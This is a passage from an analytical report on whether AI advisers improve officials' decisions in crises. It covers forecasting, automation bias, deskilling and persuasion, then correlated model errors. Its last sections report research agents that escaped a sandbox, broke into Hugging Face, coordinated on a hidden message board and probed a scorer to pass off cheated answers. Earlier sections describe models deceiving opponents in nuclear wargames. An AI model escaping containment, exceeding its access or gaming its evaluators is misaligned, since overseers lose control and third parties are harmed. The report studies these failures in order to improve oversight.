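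Li and colleagues found that the models often focused on incentives and material limits, such as the cost of forces already committed, rather than political rhetoric. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with several actors and ambiguous signals. By analogy, a tool might be good at working out when the hospitals' generators will run out of fuel, but much worse at working out why a neighbouring government has put its cyber units on alert. The models also predicted at first that the conflict would be contained quickly, and shifted to predicting a longer one only as events accumulated. If a crisis tool did the same, its early briefings would be too reassuring just when preparation is easiest. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier study, EvolveCast, in which models revised their forecasts too little in response to new evidence.

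The study covers only one war, and the researchers intended to examine how models reason, not to rank forecasters. They also assembled the news for the models, whereas in a ministry, deciding which of 400 reports to read is a large part of the work.

### Whether people do better with AI's help

An accurate tool doesn't guarantee good decisions, because an official may ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by about 0.23 standard deviations, a small but real loss.

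People with AI still did better on average than people without it. For example, an official might diagnose 70 per cent of faults correctly alone and 80 per cent with an AI tool, even though the tool would get 85 per cent right without the official.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A ministry deciding whether to buy a tool should compare officials who have it with officials who don't, and the average result favours buying. The comparison between officials using AI and AI alone matters when deciding whether to delegate to AI in an emergency. If human review makes the answers worse, somebody will propose removing the reviewer, and the average accuracy figures will support them. But those figures leave out other reasons for keeping a person in charge, such as accountability and the chance to stop a rare but disastrous error.

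Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone also found that the results varied with the task. Combinations tended to lose accuracy when people had to make a decision, and did better when they had to create something, such as a text. They tended to gain when people alone were better than AI alone, and to lose when AI was better, probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most used much weaker AI than today's, but the finding isn't obviously out of date. If AI has caught up with experts at forecasting, more officials now do harm when they correct it.

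More recent work shows that a formula can combine forecasts usefully even when a person might not. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, built an AI forecaster that did worse than prices in busy prediction markets. But averaging its forecasts with those prices gave better results than the prices alone, so the AI had picked up something the traders had missed.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, explain when this happens. Call the existing forecast *g* (from a market, a crowd or a statistical model), the AI's forecast *f*, and the outcome *y*. The combined forecast moves some fraction λ of the way from *g* to *f*:

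*h* = *g* + λ(*f* − *g*)

Write *d* for the disagreement, *f* − *g*, and *e* for the existing forecast's error, *g* − *y*. The best choice of λ improves the average Brier score by:

(average of *d* × *e*)² ÷ (average of *d*²)

The AI's own accuracy appears nowhere in the formula. What counts is whether its disagreements tend to point away from the existing forecast's errors.

Suppose the ministry's officials give a 60 per cent chance to each of ten regional power cuts, and six of them happen. The officials' average Brier score is 0.24. The tool is far too optimistic. It gives 30 per cent to the six power cuts that happen and 10 per cent to the four that don't, for a worse score of about 0.30. But it rates the power cuts that happen as more likely than those that don't, while the officials rate all ten the same. Moving the officials' forecasts 31 per cent of the way towards the tool's lowers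 the score to about 0.225, better than either alone.

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether AI models could improve existing forecasts, using 4,974 resolved questions and four openly available models that could not search the web. The best model's Brier score was about 25 per cent worse than that of the existing forecasts, yet adding the models' forecasts to the existing ones improved them by 3.35 per cent. The models helped more on questions where few people had traded or forecast, which is encouraging for crises that have attracted little attention. Showing a model the existing forecast before it answered roughly halved the improvement. A ministry could easily apply this finding by asking officials to write down their own estimates before they open the tool and not to share those estimates with it.

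But the right fraction has to come from past results. The system that Tiwari and colleagues built gives the AI models no weight until at least 150 earlier questions have resolved. The ministry could collect that many by forecasting ordinary events, such as daily demand and repair times, but the fraction that works for a storm may be wrong for an attack. The experiment also did not test what officials would do without a formula. If the tool gives a minister a forecast of 30 per cent and her staff give her 60, she will probably not settle on the 51 per cent that a formula might give.

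### What simulated wars can show

Crisis simulations resemble the minister's problem more than a question about Tesla does, but their results are easy to misinterpret. A model that plays a leader has to choose moves, while one that advises a leader has to describe the situation, set out options and give its level of confidence, so that a person can choose. Performance in one role doesn't establish much about performance in the other.

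*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models of the time with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the models simulated the teams' responses. The models and the experts broadly agreed on what to do but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When models acted out the discussion within a team, the simulated players agreed with one another far too easily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the result.

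Those models are now old, so the study is mainly useful for showing what to test in new ones. It is directly relevant to Forethought's scenario tool. If the tool's models portray every actor as reasonable in the same way, the tool will miss crises caused by people who are stubborn, frightened or badly advised.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed, and sometimes deceived them. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose to surrender or make a real concession, although they sometimes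 reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit and became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

These results are alarming if anyone plans to let a model command armed forces. They are weaker evidence about how models would perform as advisers, because nobody asked them to warn a human leader about the risks of each option. All the players were AI systems, so the games don't show whether people facing the same rules would have been more cautious, and the losses were fictional. The effect of the deadline is still worth testing with models as advisers, since the minister's tool will also work under time pressure.

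Payne's games are most relevant to the scenario tool. Suppose a neighbouring government would back down in four confrontations out of ten, but the model playing it never does. If a confrontation escalates whenever the neighbour stands firm, the simulation will show escalation every time, although the true rate is 60 per cent. The minister might then take a drastic step to avoid a danger the tool has exaggerated.

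Some developers use AI for the older kind of scenario planning, which doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. *Deep Future* describes an agent that maps the forces at work in a situation, builds several scenarios and suggests warning signs to watch for. Its developer says it does a multi-day analysis in 15 minutes, with results that are promising but not as good as an experienced facilitator's. This personal impression doesn't establish that people who use the agent prepare better.

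### Two uses in real emergencies

Watch Duty is a non-profit wildfire alert app in the United States, run by current and retired firefighters, dispatchers and other responders. The first news of a fire often comes over old analogue radio, and a Watch Duty volunteer may be listening to up to 20 channels. Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026) describes a tool that turns noisy radio traffic into searchable text. Google staff spent six months building it with Watch Duty, using more than 20,000 hours of recordings.

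One night in July 2026, the fast-moving Railroad Fire started in Washington state. The tool transcribed the first emergency dispatch and flagged it in under 30 seconds. Watch Duty's team then verified the fire and sent its first overnight alert of the kind that sounds even on a silenced phone. According to Google, this helped residents leave before the flames reached their homes.

Google supplied all the figures, and it has an interest in the tool's success. It says that the share of words transcribed wrongly on poor-quality radio fell from 38 to about 22 per cent, and that volunteers' satisfaction with their transcription tools rose from 35 to 92 per cent. The improvement is large, but the tool still gets more than one word in five wrong. Google does not report how long a volunteer would have taken to notice the same dispatch, how many fires the tool has missed, or how often it raises a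 false alarm.

False alarms matter because new fires are a tiny share of radio traffic. Suppose the channels carry 100,000 messages a day, of which 50 report new fires. A tool that catches 45 of those and wrongly flags only one in 200 of the rest would raise about 500 false alarms a day, so only about one flag in 12 would be a real fire. The tool would still be a great help to volunteers who can listen to the recording and check other sources, but it would be useless for waking the public automatically.

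A few months later, after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, an Alabama county official published a graphic of where a "sting jet" of violent wind might hit, the environmental news outlet Grist reported in October. He had made it with a chatbot because he wanted local people to take the risk seriously, but it was not meteorologically accurate. Grist heard the story from Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama and had heard it from a meteorologist. Grist did not report that the graphic caused any harm.

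The two cases differ in several ways besides luck. Google and Watch Duty built their tool for one narrow task and tuned it on recordings of that task, while the official used a general chatbot for something that requires a weather model. Volunteers could check the transcript against its source within seconds, but checking the graphic took a meteorologist, and none saw it before the public did. The official had also decided what he wanted people to conclude before he asked for the picture. A chatbot that does what it is told can be a good assistant but a bad source of evidence, and an official in a hurry may not notice when he is relying on it for evidence.

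Grist found that few disaster agencies officially allow chatbots, but that experts think unofficial use is widespread. It also describes a case in which AI clearly helped. A county in New Mexico had sent a flood warning that misspelt "breached" and left out who was sending it, where the water was rising and who had to leave. A model from the company EM1 rewrote it in seconds as a clear instruction to go to higher ground, with advice not to walk or drive through the water. But the new version had blanks for the location and the evacuation area, which only someone in the county could fill in.

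This fits the finding of Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that people and AI work together better when creating something than when making decisions. EM1's executives go further, saying their model already writes better alerts than almost any human emergency manager. That is the company's own claim, and the disaster researcher who showed Grist the example also supplied the research that EM1 used to train the model. About a hundred agencies and school districts have contracts with EM1, but none lets it send extreme-weather alerts automatically.

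Other tools for sorting reports are at an earlier stage. Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes a model that labels social media posts by type of disaster, whether they contain useful information and what kind of help people need. The researchers tested it on posts that people had already labelled, and no agency has used it during a live disaster.

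### From better information to better choices

The evidence that AI helps gets weaker as the work moves from noticing an event to deciding how to respond. AI can speed up detection when people already know what signal to look for, such as a dispatcher's report of a fire, although the best real example relies on the developer's account. The gains from AI summaries and drafts are easy to see in individual cases, but nobody has shown how often a crisis summary omits a crucial report. In forecasting, AI matches experts on ordinary questions with short deadlines, but there is much less reason to trust it on the minister's question about the effects of a shutdown.

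None of the studies described here shows that having an AI adviser helps officials make better choices in a real crisis. The forecasting tournaments assess only the probabilities, the statistical combinations involve no officials, and the models in Payne's games made the choices themselves. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, so some officials may already be using such forecasts to make decisions. Hiring Mantic shows that the government found the forecasts worth trying, but it doesn't show what the government did differently or whether the result was better.

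## Whether people can still check the tool and work without it

An AI tool that improves decisions on average can still do great harm in a single crisis where it is wrong. Officials then have to notice the mistake, know how to do the work themselves, and keep to their own view even when the tool's argument for another is persuasive. Researchers have studied all three abilities, but mostly in doctors, students and members of the public rather than officials in an emergency.

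### Noticing a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for it in a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

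People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge makes them careful. If so, a half-day introduction to the ministry's tool could make staff trust it more than they would with no introduction.

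The result is hard to interpret because it counts people who switched to correct advice as well as wrong advice. In practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 out of five aircraft, little better than guessing, so following advice was often sensible. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants of similar age and education. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right; for rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers' adjusted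 estimates were about 8 and 18 per cent. The cadets had received some training in AI, but they had also chosen military careers, so the comparison can't show that the training made the difference.

Both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, perhaps partly because they were confident in their first answer. Ignoring correct advice from a machine can be as deadly as following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. So teaching the ministry's staff to distrust their tool would be a poor solution.

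Participants in both experiments gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the ministry's officials start their day by reading the tool's briefing. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they have to decide first. The aircraft experiments may therefore understate the problem for the ministry.

A good record can also make people less watchful, and the ministry's tool has had five years to build one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from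 82 to 46 per cent, and inexperienced ones' from 80 to 20 per cent.

Language models can add sources to their answers, which should make checking easier. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions without help, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

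Doctors who had been right when the model was wrong were more likely to give up their answer if a source seemed to support the model. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support the model. The numbers are small, and nobody assigned the sources at random, so difficult questions may explain part of the gap. Trusting a supported answer was still usually reasonable, since the model was right on 93 per cent of questions where most doctors thought a source supported it, and on 66 per cent of the others.

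This matters for provenance tracing, which looked like the safest of the crisis tools. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the tool helped on balance only if it misled officials in fewer than 25 per cent of crises. That limit would rise to 81 per cent if officials rejected misleading advice as often as the doctors did when no source supported it, but only to 34 per cent if they rejected it as often as the doctors did when a source appeared to support it.

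Training does not make people immune to wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, in which doctors trained to work with AI received either error-free advice or advice with mistakes in it. A notice for a talk on this research, KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), reports that accuracy dropped by 14 percentage points when the model was confident and wrong, although the notice's comparison is with doctors who had no AI, rather than those given error-free advice. The notice also reports an earlier trial in which AI training raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. Such training is worth having, but a separate check is still needed.

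There is less evidence on time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI system that was not a language model. They replaced a correct judgement with the system's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The rate was the same with and without time pressure, but errors seemed larger under pressure. The researchers had too few cases for a proper statistical test.

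Some medical trials have found very little harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), wrong AI answers led pathologists into error in only 12 of the 5,264 assessments they made with AI help. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those assessments, so the pathologists had few chances to be misled. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a statistical test could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show what they would do with a bad answer.

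The pathologists could also look at the tissue themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, says that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify independently. Officials are therefore less likely to question the tool's advice on the shutdown than its date for the substation video.

### Keeping the skill

Once officials suspect the tool is wrong, they need to be able to work without it. Bainbridge argued that skills fade when a machine takes over the task. The best-known evidence that AI can have this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for precancerous growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it.

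Four Polish centres began using AI to detect growths during colonoscopies at the end of 2021, and from then on chose at random which examinations would use it. Researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the same 19 doctors performed all of these examinations, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent afterwards (145 of 648). HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true drop could be small.

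AI may not have caused all of the decline. Nobody assigned some centres to adopt AI and others to go without, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could have contributed. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have been paying less attention instead. Scientific American reports that the researchers suggest constant exposure to AI can make clinicians less motivated and less focused. Attention might recover quickly once the AI is gone. A ministry whose experienced officers have retired has a worse problem, because their successors may never have learned the job.

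Experiments on learning are more relevant to those successors. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking for simulated AI help, then alone again. They asked more often when help was cheap, and those who asked did worse in the final round. They may have been struggling already, so the help might not be the whole cause. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI improves people's work at the time but leaves their later unaided performance flat or lower. The results vary a lot with how the help is designed.

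The overview argues that records of AI use show how well people work with the tool but not what they are learning, though it doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. The ministry's records would have the same gap. They could show five years of excellent morning briefings even if nobody under 35 had ever written one alone.

Some people seem to learn well with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who also appeared on the rosters of elite competitions. Among newer programmers who reached one of these competitions, a greater shift towards AI use was associated with better performance where AI was banned. That may be because the competitions admit only people who have managed to learn, so it doesn't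 show that AI would help an average recruit.

Board games are another hopeful example, because people have become better players after exposure to AI systems that beat the best humans. But players find out who won and can replay the game to see which moves decided it. Officials could get similar feedback by practising on old blackouts whose causes are known, with AI setting the exercises and criticising their answers. They would get much less feedback from reading the AI's finished briefings.

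### Being persuaded of something false

An official who can work out the cause might still be talked out of the right answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three, participants discussed a UK policy question by text with an AI system or a human, without being told which, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

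The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI shifted them by another 4.6 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 payment to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p and AI by about 21p.

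AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had been coached for about eight hours on how it had beaten them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims, whose share had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had made things up.

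The experiments don't show how often an AI adviser would talk officials into a bad decision. The participants were talking to a stranger about decisions they would never have to make, with at most £1 at stake. A minister's staff can consult colleagues and other sources, and may have to defend their decision at an inquiry. The researchers also told the AI systems to persuade, whereas a crisis adviser is supposed to inform.

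The finding about false claims is more relevant, because it doesn't depend on anyone intending to deceive. If the tool identifies the wrong cause, it can still produce 40 plausible supporting details within a minute, and officials may be no better than the participants at picking out the false ones. An official who drafts the minister's note with the tool could also come to agree with what it suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved their opinions towards the ones it suggested.

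When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect after about four and a half months. That is reassuring about opinions people have time to reconsider, but the minister will sign or refuse the shutdown order within hours of reading the advice.

The ministry could copy the restriction that removed AI's advantage by limiting the tool to half a page, and require a source for each claim. The limit would have a drawback, since participants thought they learned less from the shorter messages, but half a page is about as much as an official can check in a morning.

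### Which safeguards researchers have tested

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has the best support and takes little effort. Explanations are less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. An explanation that points to a time in a log is therefore more useful than one that describes the tool's reasoning at length.

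Drills without the tool are harder to assess. Bainbridge recommended regular practice by hand. Doctors at the Polish centres got some, because they still did randomly chosen examinations without AI, but their detection rate fell anyway. These examinations weren't designed as training, and the rate might have fallen further without them, but the result suggests that occasionally switching the tool off may not be enough. Drills probably also need feedback on what people missed. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that there is no established remedy for this loss of skill.

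The case for keeping staff who have their own sources is also partly indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that the most effective design measures against automation bias make people question the output and verify it independently. But none of the experiments described above compared a team that had its own contacts and reports with a team that had only the tool. Nor did any test a full fallback, meaning a rehearsed way of doing the whole task when the tool is unavailable or people don't trust it.

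### Rejecting the tool's account on the second day

At hour 30 in this version of the fictional blackout, the ministry's tool wrongly attributes the power cuts to the logistics company's agents and recommends closing the data centres. The grid operator's software update caused the cuts, and the agents have been clumsily trying to reroute electricity.

To find this out, two duty officers would need to have written down the possible causes before they opened the tool's briefing, with rough probabilities and the evidence that would change their minds. The order of events is an obvious example of such evidence. An officer phones the substations and learns that the first breaker opened at 5.40 in the morning. An engineer checks the substations' records and finds that the agents' first command arrived at 6.10, so the agents may have made the blackout worse, but they did not start it.

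The tool's briefing might cite six true reports that the agents sent unauthorised commands, but none of them shows that the commands came first. Many of the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment accepted a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it, so the officers would need practice in checking whether a source supports the conclusion or only mentions the same agents.

These checks might take two hours with a current phone list and an engineer who knows which records to read. Otherwise, the ministry could spend most of the second day finding somebody to ask. The officers also need to know who can tell the minister that the tool is wrong, and what to propose instead of the shutdown. Suspending the agents' access to outside systems is the obvious alternative, if the provider has rehearsed it.

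The ministry could practise this once a month by having staff write the morning briefing without the tool, then compare it with the tool's version. In some drills, the organisers would plant a false account in the tool's version. In others, they would include a surprising account that is true, because staff who see only false ones will learn to reject any surprising account. The score should count both false accounts that staff accept and true ones that they reject.

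A year of drills like this would teach staff a good deal but measure their performance badly. If three of the twelve drills contain a planted error, a team that normally catches only two errors in three has about a 30 per cent chance of catching all three. The ministry would need many more short exercises, or results pooled with other ministries, before it could estimate how often its staff would notice an error.

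## Whether the tools hold up when AI systems cause the crisis

Unlike a storm, AI agents that cause a blackout may use the same kind of model as the AI tool advising a ministry on its response, and may run in the same data centre. Drills can show how often staff notice the tool's errors in ordinary emergencies, but the tool might make many more errors when it has to explain the behaviour of systems like itself.

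An AI adviser could fail in several ways during a crisis caused by AI agents. AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the adviser may misread an unusual instruction just as the agents did and not recognize their behavior as a mistake. The adviser and the agents may also depend on the same provider, and if the provider switches off a model to stop the agents, every tool built on that model stops too. The agents may change the logs the adviser reads or leave messages that influence it. Finally, the adviser may have aims that conflict with its users', as in Christiano's example of a system that gives reasonable advice in order to gain influence.

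### What a second adviser is worth

An obvious precaution is to buy a second adviser and compare the two. Suppose each one misleads officials in 30 per cent of the crises that AI systems cause. Both mislead them in 9 per cent of these crises if their failures are independent (30% × 30%), but in 30 per cent if their failures always coincide, in which case the second adviser doesn't help.

The earlier figures put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent with a sound adviser, 60 per cent with a misleading one and 30 per cent with none. A single adviser that misleads in 30 per cent of cases therefore gives:

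70% × 20% + 30% × 60% = 32%

The ministry would do slightly better without it, because 30 per cent is above the break-even point of 25.

Suppose the ministry has two such advisers. Officials follow them when they agree and ignore both when they disagree. When officials ignore both, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent, as it is with no adviser. If both mislead in a share *q* of crises, both are sound in 40% + *q* and they disagree in 60% − 2*q*. The overall chance of disaster is then 26% + 20% × *q*. This is 27.8 per cent if the advisers fail independently, but rises to 32 per cent, the same as with one adviser, if they always fail together. Having two advisers is therefore better than having none only if both mislead in fewer than 20 per cent of crises.

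This assumes that two misleading advisers give the same false account. If their accounts differed, officials would at least see that something was wrong. It also assumes that officials can still do the work themselves when the advisers disagree.

### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Such agreement would falsely reassure the ministry. The study used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from another.

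On the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

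Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two people might also choose the same one. But for the ministry, the reason for the agreement matters less than the risk that a second opinion will repeat the first one's mistake.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used different models to screen job applicants. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview from any of them, but when each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of the agreement between models may reflect real differences between applicants, but the result shows how little variety 20 separate choices of model can produce.

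More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

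κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of zero means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a κ of one means they agree completely. The full version also uses the probabilities models assign to each answer and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

In the two-adviser example, where each adviser either misleads or doesn't, the share of crises in which both mislead is 9% + 21% × κ. The pair stops being better than no adviser when κ reaches about 0.52. A ministry could estimate κ by testing both advisers on the same past cases, but it would need many cases involving AI systems, and few exist.

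Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. In another experiment, nine models judged other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 per cent of a more capable Llama model's. If the ministry asked a third AI system to decide between its advisers, that system might favour the one more like itself.

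These studies used models that companies have since replaced, and most of the evidence comes from exam questions with one right answer, so the studies can't show how often two current advisers would give the same false explanation of a blackout. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they found correlations and did not establish causes. But the results are a good reason not to assume that advisers from two companies fail independently.

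The same problem affects the methods developers use to make AI systems safe. Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) checks seven such techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail. Developers often combine imperfect techniques in the hope that one will work when another doesn't. Dung and Mai point out that this adds no protection if all the techniques fail under the same conditions. For example, a developer might train an adviser on people's ratings, then have a second model trained on similar ratings check its answers. Both would let through a false explanation that people find convincing. The paper analyses how techniques could fail and doesn't supply a figure to replace the invented 30 per cent.

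### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 is a real test of whether people can understand a fast crisis caused by AI systems. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, in computing environments meant to have no internet access. The agents found a way out. Between 11 and 13 July, without being told to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and data.

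OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the internal tests lacked several of the company's usual protections. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work. It also ran the tests without the instructions and automatic reviews that restrain its public products, or the monitors that read a model's reasoning. This is close to the failure that Dung and Mai describe, because several protections were missing for the same reason, that the tests were internal.

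The dates below, which come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, show how slowly people put the evidence together.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
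| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI took the affected server offline; those leading the response did not grasp the board's significance |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the intruders |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it, without knowing whose they were |
| 19 July | A separate alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence and realised that they were probably investigating the same agents |
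| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports |

Hugging Face was the first to recognise an attack on its systems, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model sorting security signals helped to flag the break-in. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the timeline in hours, a job that the company says would usually take days. Advocates of crisis tools can fairly count this as a success. But the company has since arranged for serious alerts to page someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that people responded too slowly over the weekend of the incident.

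The quick response did not reveal who was responsible. In its announcement, Hugging Face considered two possibilities, a commercial model that someone had tricked into breaking its rules and a freely available model without restrictions. The main attacker was in fact an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing. This was discovered nine days after the break-in, whereas the minister in the fictional blackout has three days.

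The breakthrough came when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company held evidence the other needed, much as the ministry and the cloud provider do. A better adviser at either company might have asked for that evidence sooner, but it would still have needed the other company's cooperation to get it.

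A different problem is that OpenAI let the test continue despite early warnings. Staff had found the message board two weeks before the attack. OpenAI now has clearer rules on who can stop a test. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff can follow this rule without a better explanation of what the agents are doing, because it sets out beforehand what to do without one.

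People also took a long time to work out what the agents were trying to do. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a reconstruction by Hugging Face, which concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. But in August the outside investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already obtained an answer by cheating, but believed the scorer would reject it unless they appeared to have found it properly. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

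During the attack, an adviser that treated answers as the agents' goal might have predicted that the agents would stop once they had them, but they kept going.

### Using AI to investigate AI

The outside investigators were two people from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack.

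The agents' behaviour was highly correlated. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, so a message that persuaded one was likely to persuade others. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Even if copies of a model share a weakness, some may never encounter the conditions that expose it.

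The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of what individual agents thought and did, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read all this themselves, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model, so the investigators were using one of the models involved in the attack to explain it. The ministry would face the same difficulty.

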